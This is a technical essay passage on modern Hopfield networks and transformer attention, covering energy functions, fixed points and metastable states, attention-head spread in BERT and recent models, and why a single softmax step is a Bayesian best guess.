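This is the attention formula, except that the values here come from the keys. A transformer computes them directly from the token vectors, the rows of $Y$, as $V = YW_V$. Ramsauer and colleagues obtain this form by replacing the product $W_KW_V$ with a single free matrix. The replacement lets a value carry information that the key leaves out, since a token vector in the original transformer has 512 entries and a key only 64.

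The result stays exact for any value matrix if we treat the token vectors themselves as the patterns and $W_KW_Q^Tr$ as the state. This only regroups the same product, so the scores do not change. The update returns a weighted average of token vectors, and $W_V$ then maps that average to the output. A head of the original transformer therefore performs exactly one Hopfield update followed by a linear map. This identity holds for any weights, including random ones, so it doesn't show whether the patterns in a trained model are far enough apart for the update to single one out.

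### What the memory contains

Bal (2020) points out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Attention Mechanisms in Transformers* that a Hopfield network takes its stored patterns as given, whereas a self-attention layer generates them from its input. The memory has one pattern per token of the prompt, and the next prompt replaces all of them. In a model that generates text from left to right, a query can attend only to the keys of its own token and earlier ones, so each position has a slightly different memory.

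The right continuation of the prompt "Ola has a cat, Tovo, and a dog, Bask. The cat's name is" is "Tovo", and a made-up attention head can show how the name is retrieved. Suppose that each name is one token and that earlier layers have already added to its vector whether it names a cat or a dog. The head's keys have two entries, with $(3,0)$ for "Tovo" because it names a cat and $(0,3)$ for "Bask" because it names a dog. At the final "is", the query is $(2,0)$. Leaving the other tokens aside, the scores are $6/\sqrt2\approx4.24$ for "Tovo" and 0 for "Bask". The softmax gives "Tovo" a weight of 0.986, so the output is almost entirely the value of "Tovo".

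If we swap the two names in the prompt, the same matrices give "Bask" the key $(3,0)$ and the head returns the value of "Bask". The head would work equally well for names that appear in no training document. Training produced the matrices, which encode the rule that a query about a cat matches a cat's name, but the retrieved item came from the prompt.

This is lookup rather than memorization. The deflationary argument needs both, because its "stored patterns" are supposed to come from training, while the patterns in attention are tokens the model has just received. Even if all three premises were true, they would only show that a transformer finds things in its prompt, which wouldn't rule out a world model. The keys in later layers are computed from earlier ones, and could encode the position of a chess piece as easily as the kind of animal a name belongs to. A transformer can also memorize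 training data, but it has to store that data in its weights.

The attention formula used in language models can also search training data if someone stores the data in the memory. Ramsauer and colleagues built a layer for this purpose, called HopfieldLayer, whose stored patterns stay the same for every input. In their drug-design experiments, the patterns were the training molecules, the query was a new molecule, and the values came from the training labels. The output was then an average of the known labels, weighted by how similar each training molecule was to the new one. This network can fairly be described as looking up its training data. Its method is close to the nearest-neighbour method in statistics, and it set new records on two of four benchmarks.

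### Memories that return something else

In the example with the cat, the key encoded "name of a cat" and the value encoded "Tovo". A Hopfield network would have returned the key. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Hopfield Networks*, call a memory autoassociative if it returns the pattern that it matched and heteroassociative if it returns something attached to that pattern. They write both kinds as

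$$z = P\;\mathrm{sep}\big(\mathrm{sim}(M,q)\big).$$

A similarity function scores the query $q$ against each pattern in the memory $M$. A separation function enlarges the differences between the scores, and a projection matrix $P$ then turns the separated scores into an output. If $P$ contains the same patterns as $M$, the memory is autoassociative.

| Model | Similarity | Separation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
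| Hopfield network of 1982 | dot product | none | matched pattern |
| Sparse distributed memory | number of differing entries | threshold | attached pattern |
| Dense associative memory | dot product | power | matched pattern |
| Continuous Hopfield network | dot product | softmax | matched pattern |
| Attention | dot product | softmax | value |

(Sparse distributed memory is a model that Pentti Kanerva proposed in 1988 for long binary vectors.)

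Millidge and colleagues predicted that the two kinds of memory have the same capacity when the separation function is sharp, because the first two steps have already picked out the right item. Their experiments supported this. So the capacity results for Hopfield networks apply to attention, where they describe how many tokens a query can tell apart, but they depend on sharp weights. Millidge and colleagues add that if many hidden units are active at once, the network cannot reconstruct an exact memory and acts as a feature detector instead.

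They also found that the similarity function strongly affects retrieval. They stored images, queried the memory with copies that had half their pixels masked, and counted a retrieval as correct if the result was close enough to the original. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the dot product did about as well as the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between pixels. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small colour photographs, the Manhattan distance did substantially better. In a transformer, training determines the similarity function through $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

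The proof that the energy never rises assumes that the new state is the weighted average of the patterns, so it no longer applies when the values are free to differ from the patterns. In the earlier three-pattern example with $\beta=8$, the update took the query $(0.8,0.3)$ to about $(0.982,0.018)$ and lowered the energy from 0.200 to 0.138. If the value matrix turns every vector clockwise by 90 degrees, the output is instead $(0.018,-0.982)$, which resembles none of the patterns, and the energy rises to 1.03.

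A value may also have a different length from a key, and then we cannot feed the output back as a query. Millidge and colleagues derive an energy for their general model, but the dynamics of that energy return the derivative of the similarity function. For the dot product, that derivative is the matched pattern, so the energy does not cover an arbitrary $P$.

One guarantee does survive for any queries, keys and values, though it concerns the attention weights instead of the tokens. For a query with scores $s_j$, Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, define a free energy of the weights $a_j$:

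$$F(a) = -\sum_j a_js_j + \tau\sum_j a_j\ln a_j, \qquad \tau = 1/\beta.$$

The first term of the free energy favours the highest score, and the second favours spreading the weight. The softmax weights are provably the only minimum. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 with $\tau=1$, the softmax gives a free energy of $-2.41$, compared with $-2.10$ for equal weights and $-2$ for putting all the weight on the first token. The minimum equals the log-sum-exp term in the Hopfield energy. Minimising the free energy explains how a head divides its weight between tokens, but it doesn't imply that the tokens move towards an attractor.

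### From one layer to the next

An attention layer applies the update once. If the patterns are fixed and the values equal the keys, that single update still lowers the energy, but the theorems about reaching a fixed point apply only to repeated updates.

The next layer also has its own matrices, and therefore its own keys and energy function. Bal describes the forward pass as a hierarchy of such energies. Even if each layer lowered its own energy, no common quantity would have to fall from layer to layer. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, see no reason to expect a transformer to converge to an attractor even if every layer uses the same weights.

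The main obstacle is that the keys change. Every token in self-attention supplies both a query and a key, so an update to the token "Tovo" also changes the key that later tokens will compare with their queries. The Hopfield proof assumes fixed patterns, and Hoover and colleagues stress that the keys must stay constant if the network is to run repeatedly. The original translation transformer comes closer to this where its decoder, the half that writes the translation, attends to a finished encoding of the source sentence. That encoding stays the same while the decoder's tokens change, but each decoder layer still derives new keys from it with its own matrix.

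Some mathematical models of self-attention have an energy even though the keys move, but they restrict the weights. In *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Pendharkar (2026) models tokens as unit-length vectors that move continuously instead of in layers. The total energy rises steadily (the sign convention is reversed) if two conditions hold. The matrix that produces the scores must be symmetric, so that two tokens score each other equally, and the value matrix must equal it. Small departures from the second condition are harmless. Ordinary transformers don't have to satisfy either condition. The main theorem also omits the softmax's division by the sum of exponentials. Pendharkar shows that with this division, the log-sum-exp version of the energy no longer has to rise.

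### The rest of the block

The other parts of a transformer block affect the energy too.

A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, whereas the Hopfield update replaces the old state. In the three-pattern example, even with values equal to keys, adding the output to the query gives $(1.782,0.318)$. The energy rises from 0.200 to 0.49 because the state has overshot the pattern. A weighted average of the old state and the attention output would still guarantee that the energy does not rise, since the state would move only partway towards the minimum of the bound used in the proof.

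The plain sum does lower a different energy, $-\mathrm{lse}$, which is the Hopfield energy without its quadratic term. Adding the weighted average of the keys is a gradient descent step on $-\mathrm{lse}$, and every step lowers this energy because it is concave. But without the quadratic term, nothing limits the length of the state. Further steps in the example take the state to about $(2.78,0.32)$, then $(3.78,0.32)$ and so on, past the pattern and away from it.

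*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) works out when a whole attention layer with several heads takes such a step. Within each head, the keys and values must share a matrix. The queries must also share a matrix with the output projection, which returns the head's result to the space of token vectors. The layer's energy is then the sum of its heads' energies. As before, the earlier tokens are held fixed.

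The total energy of the heads can fall while the energy of a single head rises. Pendharkar shows that this can happen with fixed-length tokens even if the heads work in separate subspaces, because keeping a token's length constant mixes the heads' contributions. We therefore can't assume that any one head in a model is lowering its own energy, even when the layer as a whole has an energy function.

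Normalization rescales token vectors to control their size, and it can do this while preserving an energy function. In Pendharkar's model, holding tokens to length one slows the change in total energy but doesn't reverse it. But in an ordinary transformer block, normalization also applies learned scales, and nothing ties these to the attention layer's energy.

Many current models encode word order with rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. The head then compares rotated queries and keys but averages unrotated values, so the regrouping that made the Hopfield identity exact for any value matrix no longer works. Xu and colleagues avoided rotary embeddings because the tied matrices would have had to depend on the positions of both tokens. Instead, they adjusted the scores according to the distance between tokens.

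The feed-forward network expands each token's vector with one matrix and compresses it with another. Xu and colleagues show that a common version of this network, together with its residual connection, is a gradient step on an energy if the two matrices are transposes of each other. In ordinary models, the matrices are independent. Even when they are tied this way, a step of fixed size can overshoot because the energy is not always concave.

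Xu and colleagues trained language models with tied attention weights and up to a few hundred million parameters, and compared them with standard Llama-type models. The tied attention layers had about half as many parameters, yet perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text, was only slightly worse. When each attention layer took two steps instead of one, some tied models did better than the standard ones. A third step brought no consistent gain. So a transformer of this size can work well with layers that follow an energy function, but this doesn't show that ordinary training leads to such layers when the weights are free.

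### Building a transformer around an energy

Hoover and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They chose an energy for the whole block first and derived the operations from it. The attention part is

$$E^{\text{ATT}} = -\frac1\beta\sum_h\sum_C\ln\sum_{B\ne C}\exp\big(\beta\,k_B^h\cdot q_C^h\big),$$

where $h$ runs over heads and $B$ and $C$ over tokens. It is low when each token's query closely matches the key of at least one other token.

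Moving one token changes both its own query and the key that all the other tokens use, so the gradient of this energy has two terms. The first is ordinary attention with tied values. The second, which standard attention lacks, moves the token towards the queries of the tokens that attend to it. Hoover and colleagues need this second term to prove that the energy falls when keys and queries move together, but it doubles the computation in attention.

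The block replaces the feed-forward network with a second Hopfield network, whose learned patterns stay the same for every input. Its energy is low when a token resembles one of these patterns. The two parts act in parallel, so each update follows the gradient of their combined energy. The raw token vectors move against the energy's gradient with respect to the normalized vectors, and the form of the normalization ensures that this can't raise the energy. The proof is for continuous time, so an implementation has to take small enough steps.

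The resulting Energy Transformer applies one block repeatedly instead of passing tokens through a stack of different blocks. Hoover and colleagues trained it to complete photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They divided each image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, hid half of them and ran 12 updates. On photographs outside the training set, the model continued fur texture and object outlines well but struggled with larger structure. For example, it did not draw both eyes on one white dog. In the early updates, the attention part supplied almost all the useful signal by passing information from visible patches to hidden ones. Later, the learned patterns sharpened the result.

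This matters for Premise 2, which says that fixed points are stored patterns. The Energy Transformer has attractors by design, and its stored patterns are patch-sized fragments. The completed photograph is near an attractor of the whole system, but neither the prompt nor the training set contained it. The examples were selected, so they don't measure how often the model produces something new, but they do show that a model can be guaranteed to have an attractor without returning a stored item.

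The quantitative tests used graphs, which represent items and the links between them. The model had the best or nearly the best results in most comparisons on finding fraudulent accounts and reviews. When classifying molecules and proteins, it beat the previous best on seven of eight datasets and scored 96.6% on the eighth, where an earlier method had reached 100%.

Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues brought the approach to text with *NRGPT* (2025), which they trained on Shakespeare, ListOps (nested operations on lists of numbers) and web text. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) describes the design, in which each token has its own energy. This energy falls during processing and settles at a constant value once the preceding tokens have settled. Working from left to right therefore avoids the problem of moving keys, because the first token can settle without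 waiting for any other, and its key then stays fixed for the second.

### Restoring the hidden state

Masumura and Taki, who wrote *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, took another part of the Hopfield network and added it to ordinary transformers. They started from a version with two sets of units, which Krotov and Hopfield introduced in 2020. The visible units hold the state, and the hidden units hold its scores against the stored patterns. If the hidden units react instantly, the scores always match the current state, and a single step of suitable size gives attention. If they react more slowly, they retain some of the earlier scores. Carried over to a transformer, the rule for layer $n$ is

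$$h_n = \alpha' h_{n-1} + (1-\alpha')\,q_nK_n^T, \qquad x_{n+1} = \alpha x_n + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{softmax}(h_n)\,V_n.$$

Here $h_n$ is a running average of the attention scores from all layers so far, and $x_n$ is the token's vector. The second equation contains the weighted residual connection that would preserve the energy guarantee if keys and values were equal and fixed. Setting $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ to zero gives ordinary attention. The change adds no trainable parameters and little computation.

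With both numbers set to 0.5, the perplexity of a small GPT-2 language model fell from 22.87 to 20.70, and that of a medium one from 20.85 to 19.61. Perplexity fell less for Llama models, for example from 14.49 to 14.29 on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. Results for images were mixed. A vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 77.1% with $\alpha=0.7$. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the largest model gained almost three points with $\alpha=0.5$, while the smallest lost one.

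Masumura and Taki then tested how well the ImageNet models transferred to four other image collections. Accuracy rose on three of them, including from 51.5% to 87.5% on cars, but fell from 95.0% to 83.6% on dogs. Such large differences are odd for two models that are one point apart on ImageNet, so the language results are better evidence that the method works.

They attribute the gains to a reduction in rank collapse, the tendency of token vectors in deep transformers to become nearly identical. In networks made only of attention layers without residual connections, the known upper bound on the differences between tokens shrinks doubly exponentially with depth. With the hidden state, the bound shrinks only exponentially. In experiments with small vision transformers that had no residual connections, a four-layer network classified 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with ordinary attention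 and 86% with the hidden state. At 12 layers, both versions performed at chance level. In full GPT-2 and vision models, the hidden state also greatly reduced the number of near-identical tokens.

None of this restores the guarantee that the energy falls. Masumura and Taki note that they let the matrices for matching and for output differ, which violates an assumption of the proof, and they leave open the question of an energy for such models. They attribute the improvement to tokens staying distinct from one another, which doesn't require the tokens to approach stored patterns or any other fixed point.

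## Which fixed points exist: single patterns, groups and the overall average

According to Premise 2, the fixed points of a Hopfield network are its stored patterns. The three-pattern network was already an exception at $\beta=1$, where it settled on a blend. Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point in the continuous network:

- If a pattern is well separated from all the others, there is a fixed point close to it.
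- If several patterns resemble one another and are well separated from the rest, there is a fixed point near the mean of that group.
- If no pattern is well separated, the only fixed point is near the mean of all the patterns.

Premise 2 holds only for fixed points near a single pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues call a fixed point near a group's mean a metastable state. These states are ordinary attractors, although in physics "metastable" usually describes a state that lasts for a while and then decays. Even a query equal to one of the group's patterns moves to the group's mean.

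The separation needed depends on $\beta$. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the network has exactly one fixed point if $\beta\,m_{\max}^2<1$, where $m_{\max}$ is the distance from the overall mean to the farthest pattern. The variance of the patterns under any softmax weights is at most $m_{\max}^2$, so under this condition the eigenvalues of the update's Jacobian stay below one. Each update therefore brings any two states closer together, and all states converge to the same point. For the three-pattern network, $m_{\max}^2$ is about 1.11, which guarantees a single fixed point for any $\beta$ below 0.9. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since this network still has only one fixed point at $\beta=1$.

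### Two patterns on a line

The smallest interesting network stores the numbers $+1$ and $-1$. Its update is

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \frac{e^{\beta\xi}-e^{-\beta\xi}}{e^{\beta\xi}+e^{-\beta\xi}} = \tanh(\beta\xi).$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from $-1$ to $1$, and here its slope at zero is $\beta$. The fixed points are where this curve meets the line $\xi^{\text{new}}=\xi$. When $\beta\le 1$, they meet only at 0, which is the mean of the two stored patterns but was never stored itself. If the network starts at the stored pattern $+1$ with $\beta=0.5$, the updates give 0.462, 0.227, 0.113 and so on toward 0.

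Above $\beta=1$, the curve is steeper than the line at zero and crosses it at two more points. Zero is still a fixed point, but an unstable one. At $\beta=2$, a state that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.197, 0.375, 0.636 and 0.854, and converges to about 0.958.

| $\beta$ | Attractors | Weight on the nearer pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 (both equally near) |
| 1.1 | ±0.503 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | ±0.859 | 0.93 |
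| 2 | ±0.958 | 0.98 |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 0.997 |

The attractors approach $\pm1$ as $\beta$ grows but never reach them. No sharp line separates a blend from a retrieved pattern. At $\beta=1.1$, the attractor at 0.503 is about halfway between the overall mean and the pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues' definition still counts $+1$ as stored, because it doesn't require the fixed point to be close to the pattern.

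A change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation. This one is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which a stable point becomes unstable and two stable ones branch off from it. *Exploring the Temperature-Dependent Phase Transition in Modern Hopfield Networks* (2023) describes a similar change for any number of equidistant patterns of equal length, with one new minimum per pattern.

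With more than two patterns, the new attractors can also appear while the average is still stable. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025) has an example with three patterns in a plane. At low $\beta$ the network has one attractor. As $\beta$ rises, the memories form through saddle-node bifurcations, in which a stable and an unstable fixed point appear together, away from the existing attractor. The network then has several attractors of different kinds, and the starting state determines which one it reaches.

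### The table of overlaps and the first threshold

Schimmenti and Ciarchi work out the bifurcations for arbitrary sets of patterns. Every fixed point is a weighted average of the patterns, so we can describe it by its list of weights $w$. The stable fixed points are the local maxima of

$$\Phi(w) = \tfrac12\,w^TGw + \frac1\beta H(w), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_i w_i\ln w_i.$$

$G$ is the Gram matrix, a table of the dot products between all pairs of patterns. The first term favours weight on a few patterns that are long or similar to one another. The second is the entropy $H$, which is largest when all the weights are equal. At low $\beta$ the entropy dominates and the weights are nearly equal. As $\beta$ rises, the dot products matter more. The patterns enter the formula only through $G$, so two sets of patterns with the same $G$ have fixed points with the same weights, whatever the patterns represent.

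The threshold given earlier for correlated data, $\beta_c = N/\lambda_{\max}$, follows from the Jacobian. With equal weights, the Jacobian is $\beta$ times the ordinary covariance matrix of the patterns, and its largest eigenvalue is $\beta\lambda_{\max}/N$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ belongs to $G$. The overall mean becomes unstable when this exceeds 1. (If the patterns do not average to zero, one subtracts their mean before computing $G$.) The two-pattern network provides a check. Its Gram matrix is

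$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 2 and 0. This gives $\beta_c=2/2=1$, the value at which the slope of $\tanh(\beta\xi)$ at zero reaches 1.

The average stops being stable at the threshold $\beta_c$, but single patterns may become attractors at a much lower $\beta$. For 100 orthogonal patterns of length one, the formula gives $\beta_c=100$, but solving the fixed-point equation shows that each pattern has its own attractor from about $\beta=7.5$. Between these values, a query close to a pattern retrieves that pattern, while a query near the average stays near the average.

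When the patterns do not average to zero, equal weights usually do not give an exact fixed point, and the single fixed point shifts gradually as $\beta$ rises. This is why the blend in the three-pattern network was at $(0,0.436)$ rather than at the mean of the patterns, $(0,0.333)$.

### From the overall mean to groups to single items

Clustered patterns can produce all three kinds of fixed point in turn. Suppose that a network stores two patterns on the right of a plane, $(0.96,0.28)$ and $(0.96,-0.28)$, and two on the left, $(-0.96,0.28)$ and $(-0.96,-0.28)$. The softmax weights factor into a horizontal and a vertical part, so the two coordinates update independently:

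$$x^{\text{new}} = 0.96\tanh(0.96\,\beta x), \qquad y^{\text{new}} = 0.28\tanh(0.28\,\beta y).$$

Each equation is the two-pattern network on a different scale. The horizontal one has its bifurcation at $\beta=1/0.96^2\approx1.09$ and the vertical one at $\beta=1/0.28^2\approx12.8$.

| $\beta$ | Attractors |
|---|---|
| below 1.09 | the overall mean, $(0,0)$ |
| 1.09 to 12.8 | two group means, for example $(\pm0.96,0)$ at $\beta=5$ |
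| above 12.8 | one per pattern, for example $(\pm0.96,\pm0.247)$ at $\beta=20$ |

At $\beta=5$, a query that starts at the first pattern keeps its horizontal coordinate of 0.96, but its vertical coordinate falls from 0.28 to 0.104, then to 0.041, and converges to zero. The final state therefore identifies only the query's group, not which member of the group it was.

Schimmenti and Ciarchi show that this order is typical of clustered data. The first split occurs along the direction in which the patterns vary most. Once nearly all the weight is on one group, the other patterns hardly matter, so the same stability test applies to that group alone. The group's mean becomes unstable when $\beta$ exceeds one divided by the largest variance within the group. In the example, that variance is $0.28^2$, which again gives a threshold of 12.8.

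As $\beta$ increases, the lowest-energy state can also change directly from the overall average to a single pattern, skipping the groups. Their formulas give the energy of three states: equal weights on all patterns, equal weights within one group, and all the weight on one pattern. For 80 patterns of length one in eight groups of ten, with an overlap of 0.9 within groups and 0.1 between them, the groups have the lowest energy between about $\beta=6$ and $\beta=50$. If the overlap within groups is only 0.2, single patterns have the lowest energy from about $\beta=10$, and the groups never have the lowest energy. The patterns in a group have to be similar enough to make up for spreading the weight over them.

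### Tests on random and real data

Schimmenti and Ciarchi tracked the entropy of the weights at the fixed points as they raised $\beta$. The entropy is high for a broad average and zero for a single pattern. With random patterns, they saw one transition, directly from the overall average to many separate attractors. For $N$ random patterns of average squared length one in $d$ dimensions, the predicted threshold is about $N/(1+\sqrt{N/d})^2$, or 25 for 100 patterns in 100 dimensions, and this formula matched the simulations well. With artificial groups and overlaps of 0.9 and 0.1, they saw two transitions for large groups but only one for small groups.

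For MNIST, they converted the digit images into feature vectors with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. They stored one, two or five images per digit, started the Hopfield network at each stored image and recorded where it ended up. The first drop in entropy occurred close to the predicted $\beta_c$. As $\beta$ rose, the fixed points changed from a mixture of many digits to more distinct mixtures and then to single images.

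The MNIST test showed little sign of a hierarchy, and the Gram matrix looked much like that of random patterns. The order in which digits became distinct mostly followed the lengths of their feature vectors. The main case shown used only one image per digit, so it could not have contained a group of threes or sevens. The test therefore supports the threshold formula more than the idea that attractors form categories.

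The blood-cell data, gene-expression profiles of cell types from the Haemopedia database, are a better test of the hierarchy. As $\beta$ rose, the entropy fell in several stages, and the fixed points moved from the overall mean to groups of related cell types and then to individual types. Schimmenti and Ciarchi compared these stages with hierarchical clustering, a standard method that repeatedly merges the most similar items. At each stage, they reconstructed the stored profiles as well as possible, once from the fixed points and once from the cluster averages. The tables of overlaps looked similar. This is good evidence that the network's attractors follow the similarities in the data, but both methods started from the same similarities, so the match doesn't show that the network reveals structure that clustering would miss.

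### A category or only an average?

A group-level attractor functions partly as a category. At $\beta=5$, the four-pattern network sends every query in the right half of the plane to the same point, including queries that don't closely resemble any stored pattern. An attention head outputs an average of values, so such a state can also extract what the members of a group have in common. If each member's value encodes "cat" together with a different name, the average keeps "cat" and blurs the names.

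Still, the average of a group may not be a possible member of it. The four patterns all have length one, but the group means have length 0.96, and they would be shorter if the groups were wider. The average of many handwritten threes is a blur that nobody would write. But if the patterns are noisy copies of one original, their errors partly cancel, and the mean is usually closer to the original than any single copy is. In this way, a network can recover an original it has never seen. Whether the mean is meaningful depends on how the data were produced, which the formula for the fixed points leaves out because it contains only the overlaps.

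The number of groups also depends on $\beta$. Nothing in the four patterns makes two groups more correct than four, so a person or a training process has to choose the level of grouping. The groups also depend on which similarities the vectors encode. Cell types form sensible families because related cells express similar genes, but photographs stored as raw pixels might be grouped by background colour.

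A world model would have to include more than group means, such as how members of a group vary and what would happen if one of their features changed. A group-level attractor is therefore a counterexample to Premise 2 but only weak evidence for a world model.

### How widely BERT's heads spread their attention

Ramsauer and colleagues used the three kinds of fixed point to classify the attention heads of BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The standard model has 12 layers of 12 heads and reads up to 512 tokens. For each query, they found the smallest number $k$ of tokens whose softmax weights add up to at least 0.90. For example, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give $k=2$. They assigned each head to one of four classes by its median $k$ over many sequences.

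| Class | Share of tokens needed | Out of 512 tokens | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | more than 1/2 | over 256 | first layer |
| II | 1/8 to 1/2 | 65 to 256 | layers 3 to 5 |
| III | 1/32 to 1/8 | 17 to 64 | last layers |
| IV | up to 1/32 | 16 or fewer | layers 6 to 8 |

BERT's heads attend most narrowly in the middle layers and more broadly again towards the end, where Ramsauer and colleagues suspect that the heads collect the information needed for the task. The broadest heads average over so many tokens that Ramsauer and colleagues proposed replacing their attention weights with bell-shaped weights that depend only on position. Determining a head's weights this way would take about 96 times fewer parameters.

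Ramsauer and colleagues also followed a smaller BERT model through training. Many heads in its middle layers switched to class IV after 9,000 to 10,000 of the 1.45 million steps, just as the model's error dropped sharply. These heads changed little afterwards. The researchers left open whether the switch helps the model or is a harmful side effect.

They describe $k$ as the size of a metastable state and conclude that most heads operate in such states. But $k$ measures how widely a single step spreads its weight, and they did not repeat the step to see where it would lead. The two can differ in either direction, as the network with patterns $+1$ and $-1$ shows:

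- At $\beta=2$, a query of 0.1 gives weights of 0.60 and 0.40, so $k=2$. Repeated updates lead to 0.958, where one pattern has 98% of the weight and $k=1$.
- At $\beta=0.5$, a query of 10 gives one pattern more than 99.99% of the weight, so $k=1$. Repeated updates lead to 0, where the weights are equal and $k=2$.

Class IV also includes heads that need up to 16 tokens, so it does not distinguish a single pattern from a small group. The measurement does show that many of BERT's heads blend a large number of tokens in the one step they take, so not every head can be described as retrieving one item, whatever its fixed points are.

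### Similar counts on recent models

More recent counts come mainly from engineers who want to reduce computation on long prompts by skipping tokens with little weight. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) applies the same 90% criterion to three heads of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. With a prompt of about 64,000 tokens, one head needed 21 tokens, another 10,468 and the third 24,621. By Ramsauer and colleagues' thresholds, the first head belongs to class IV and the other two to class II. When the prompt was twice as long, the first head still needed only 42 tokens, while the third needed 39,614. All three are retrieval heads, a minority of heads that find information far back in the text. These examples show how much such heads differ, but three heads are too few to estimate how common each class is.

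*Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues, 2025) examined all the heads of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, setting aside the first token and the most recent 2,047, which usually have high scores. In most heads, 256 of 100,000 tokens accounted for most of the remaining weight. The exception was the first layer, where attention was spread widely, as in BERT.

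The later layers match BERT less closely. *SemShareKV* (Zhao and Mastorakis, 2025) found that the number of tokens needed to account for a fixed share of attention fell with depth, apart from small fluctuations, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the paper averaged attention across all heads in a layer before counting, so a few broad heads could hide many narrow ones.

A low count does not necessarily mean a head has retrieved something. *CRISP* (2026) notes that the few tokens that matter in focused heads tend to be at predictable places, such as the start of the text or a fixed distance back. Many heads put weight on a sink, a token such as the first one in the text, when no other token is relevant. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured this in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Sinks received about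 60% of the attention weight overall and 84% in one early layer. A quarter of the heads put at least 90% of their weight on sinks for more than a fifth of the queries. Oskin's broad definition of a sink included the first 64 positions and line breaks, so these figures may include some weight on useful content.

The value of a sink is typically small, so the sink affects the output much less than its large attention weight suggests. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the first token receives 71% of the attention on average but contributes only 14% of the output. In Hopfield terms, a query that goes to a sink has found a single pattern, but the head returns almost nothing from it.

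## One attention step compared with iteration to a fixed point

An attention head that spreads its weight over hundreds of tokens can still be a good retrieval device. If the query is a noisy version of an unknown signal, a blend can be the most accurate answer available. Under simple assumptions, the softmax computes exactly that blend in one step, and repeating the step can make the answer worse.

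### The softmax average as a best guess

Suppose that someone picks one of $N$ patterns $x_1,\dots,x_N$, all equally likely and all of length $R$. We observe $\xi$, which is the chosen pattern plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sender picked pattern $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert \xi-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert \xi-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \lVert \xi-x_i\rVert^2=\lVert\xi\rVert^2-2x_i^T\xi+R^2.$$

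The terms $\lVert\xi\rVert^2$ and $R^2$ are the same for every pattern, so they cancel. What remains is $p=\mathrm{softmax}(X^T\xi/\sigma^2)$.

To turn these probabilities into a single guess $g$, we need a measure of error. The expected squared distance between the guess and the true pattern splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i p_i\lVert x_i-g\rVert^2=\sum_i p_i\lVert x_i-Xp\rVert^2+\lVert Xp-g\rVert^2.$$

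Only the second part depends on the guess, and it is zero when $g=Xp$. The best guess is therefore

$$g = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^T\xi),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is the posterior mean, the average of the possibilities weighted by how likely each one is after the observation. It is also the Hopfield update, and attention with values equal to keys. In statistical terms, the inverse temperature $\beta$ measures how far to trust the query. When there is a lot of noise, $\beta$ is small and the best guess stays close to the average of all the patterns.

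The three patterns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ show what this changes. With $\beta=1$, the update took the query $(0.8,0.3)$ further from the nearest pattern, and the iteration ended at a blend that matched none of them. If $\beta=1$ because the noise has variance 1, we can compare the possible answers by their expected squared error:

| Answer | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| one step, $(0.441,0.335)$ | 0.69 |
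| the query itself, $(0.8,0.3)$ | 0.82 |
| the fixed point, $(0,0.436)$ | 0.90 |
| the nearest pattern, $(1,0)$ | 1.12 |

One attention step gives the best answer, and iterating to the fixed point is worse than leaving the query unchanged. Returning the nearest pattern does worst because that pattern has only a 55% chance of being the right one.

### What goes wrong when the step is repeated

Feeding the estimate back in as a query treats it as a new measurement with the same noise. But the estimate contains no new evidence, and it has replaced the original measurement.

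For the stored numbers $+1$ and $-1$, the best guess from a measurement $\xi$ is $\tanh(\beta\xi)$. If $\sigma^2=0.5$, then $\beta=2$, and a measurement of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.197. An estimate this close to 0 is appropriate because the odds in favour of $+1$ are only 60 to 40. Repeating the update until it converges gives 0.958, which would be appropriate if $+1$ were almost certain, and raises the expected squared error from 0.96 to 1.54.

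With more noise, at $\beta=1$ or below, the iteration fails in the opposite way, and even a measurement that strongly favoured $+1$ ends up at 0. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that the same threshold holds for two equally likely points in any number of dimensions. Two attractors exist only if half the distance between the points exceeds the standard deviation of the noise. Depending on the noise, iterating the estimator to a fixed point therefore either gives the same value for every query or sorts queries into two clusters.

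However, the advantage of one step depends on scoring by squared error. The signal sent could not have been 0.197. If the receiver had to name the right pattern and got no credit for being close, the best choice would be the more likely pattern, $+1$, and iterating at $\beta=2$ leads to the correct side. The same applies to a memory that has to return a valid item, but a layer that passes an intermediate estimate to later layers may do better to keep the uncertainty.

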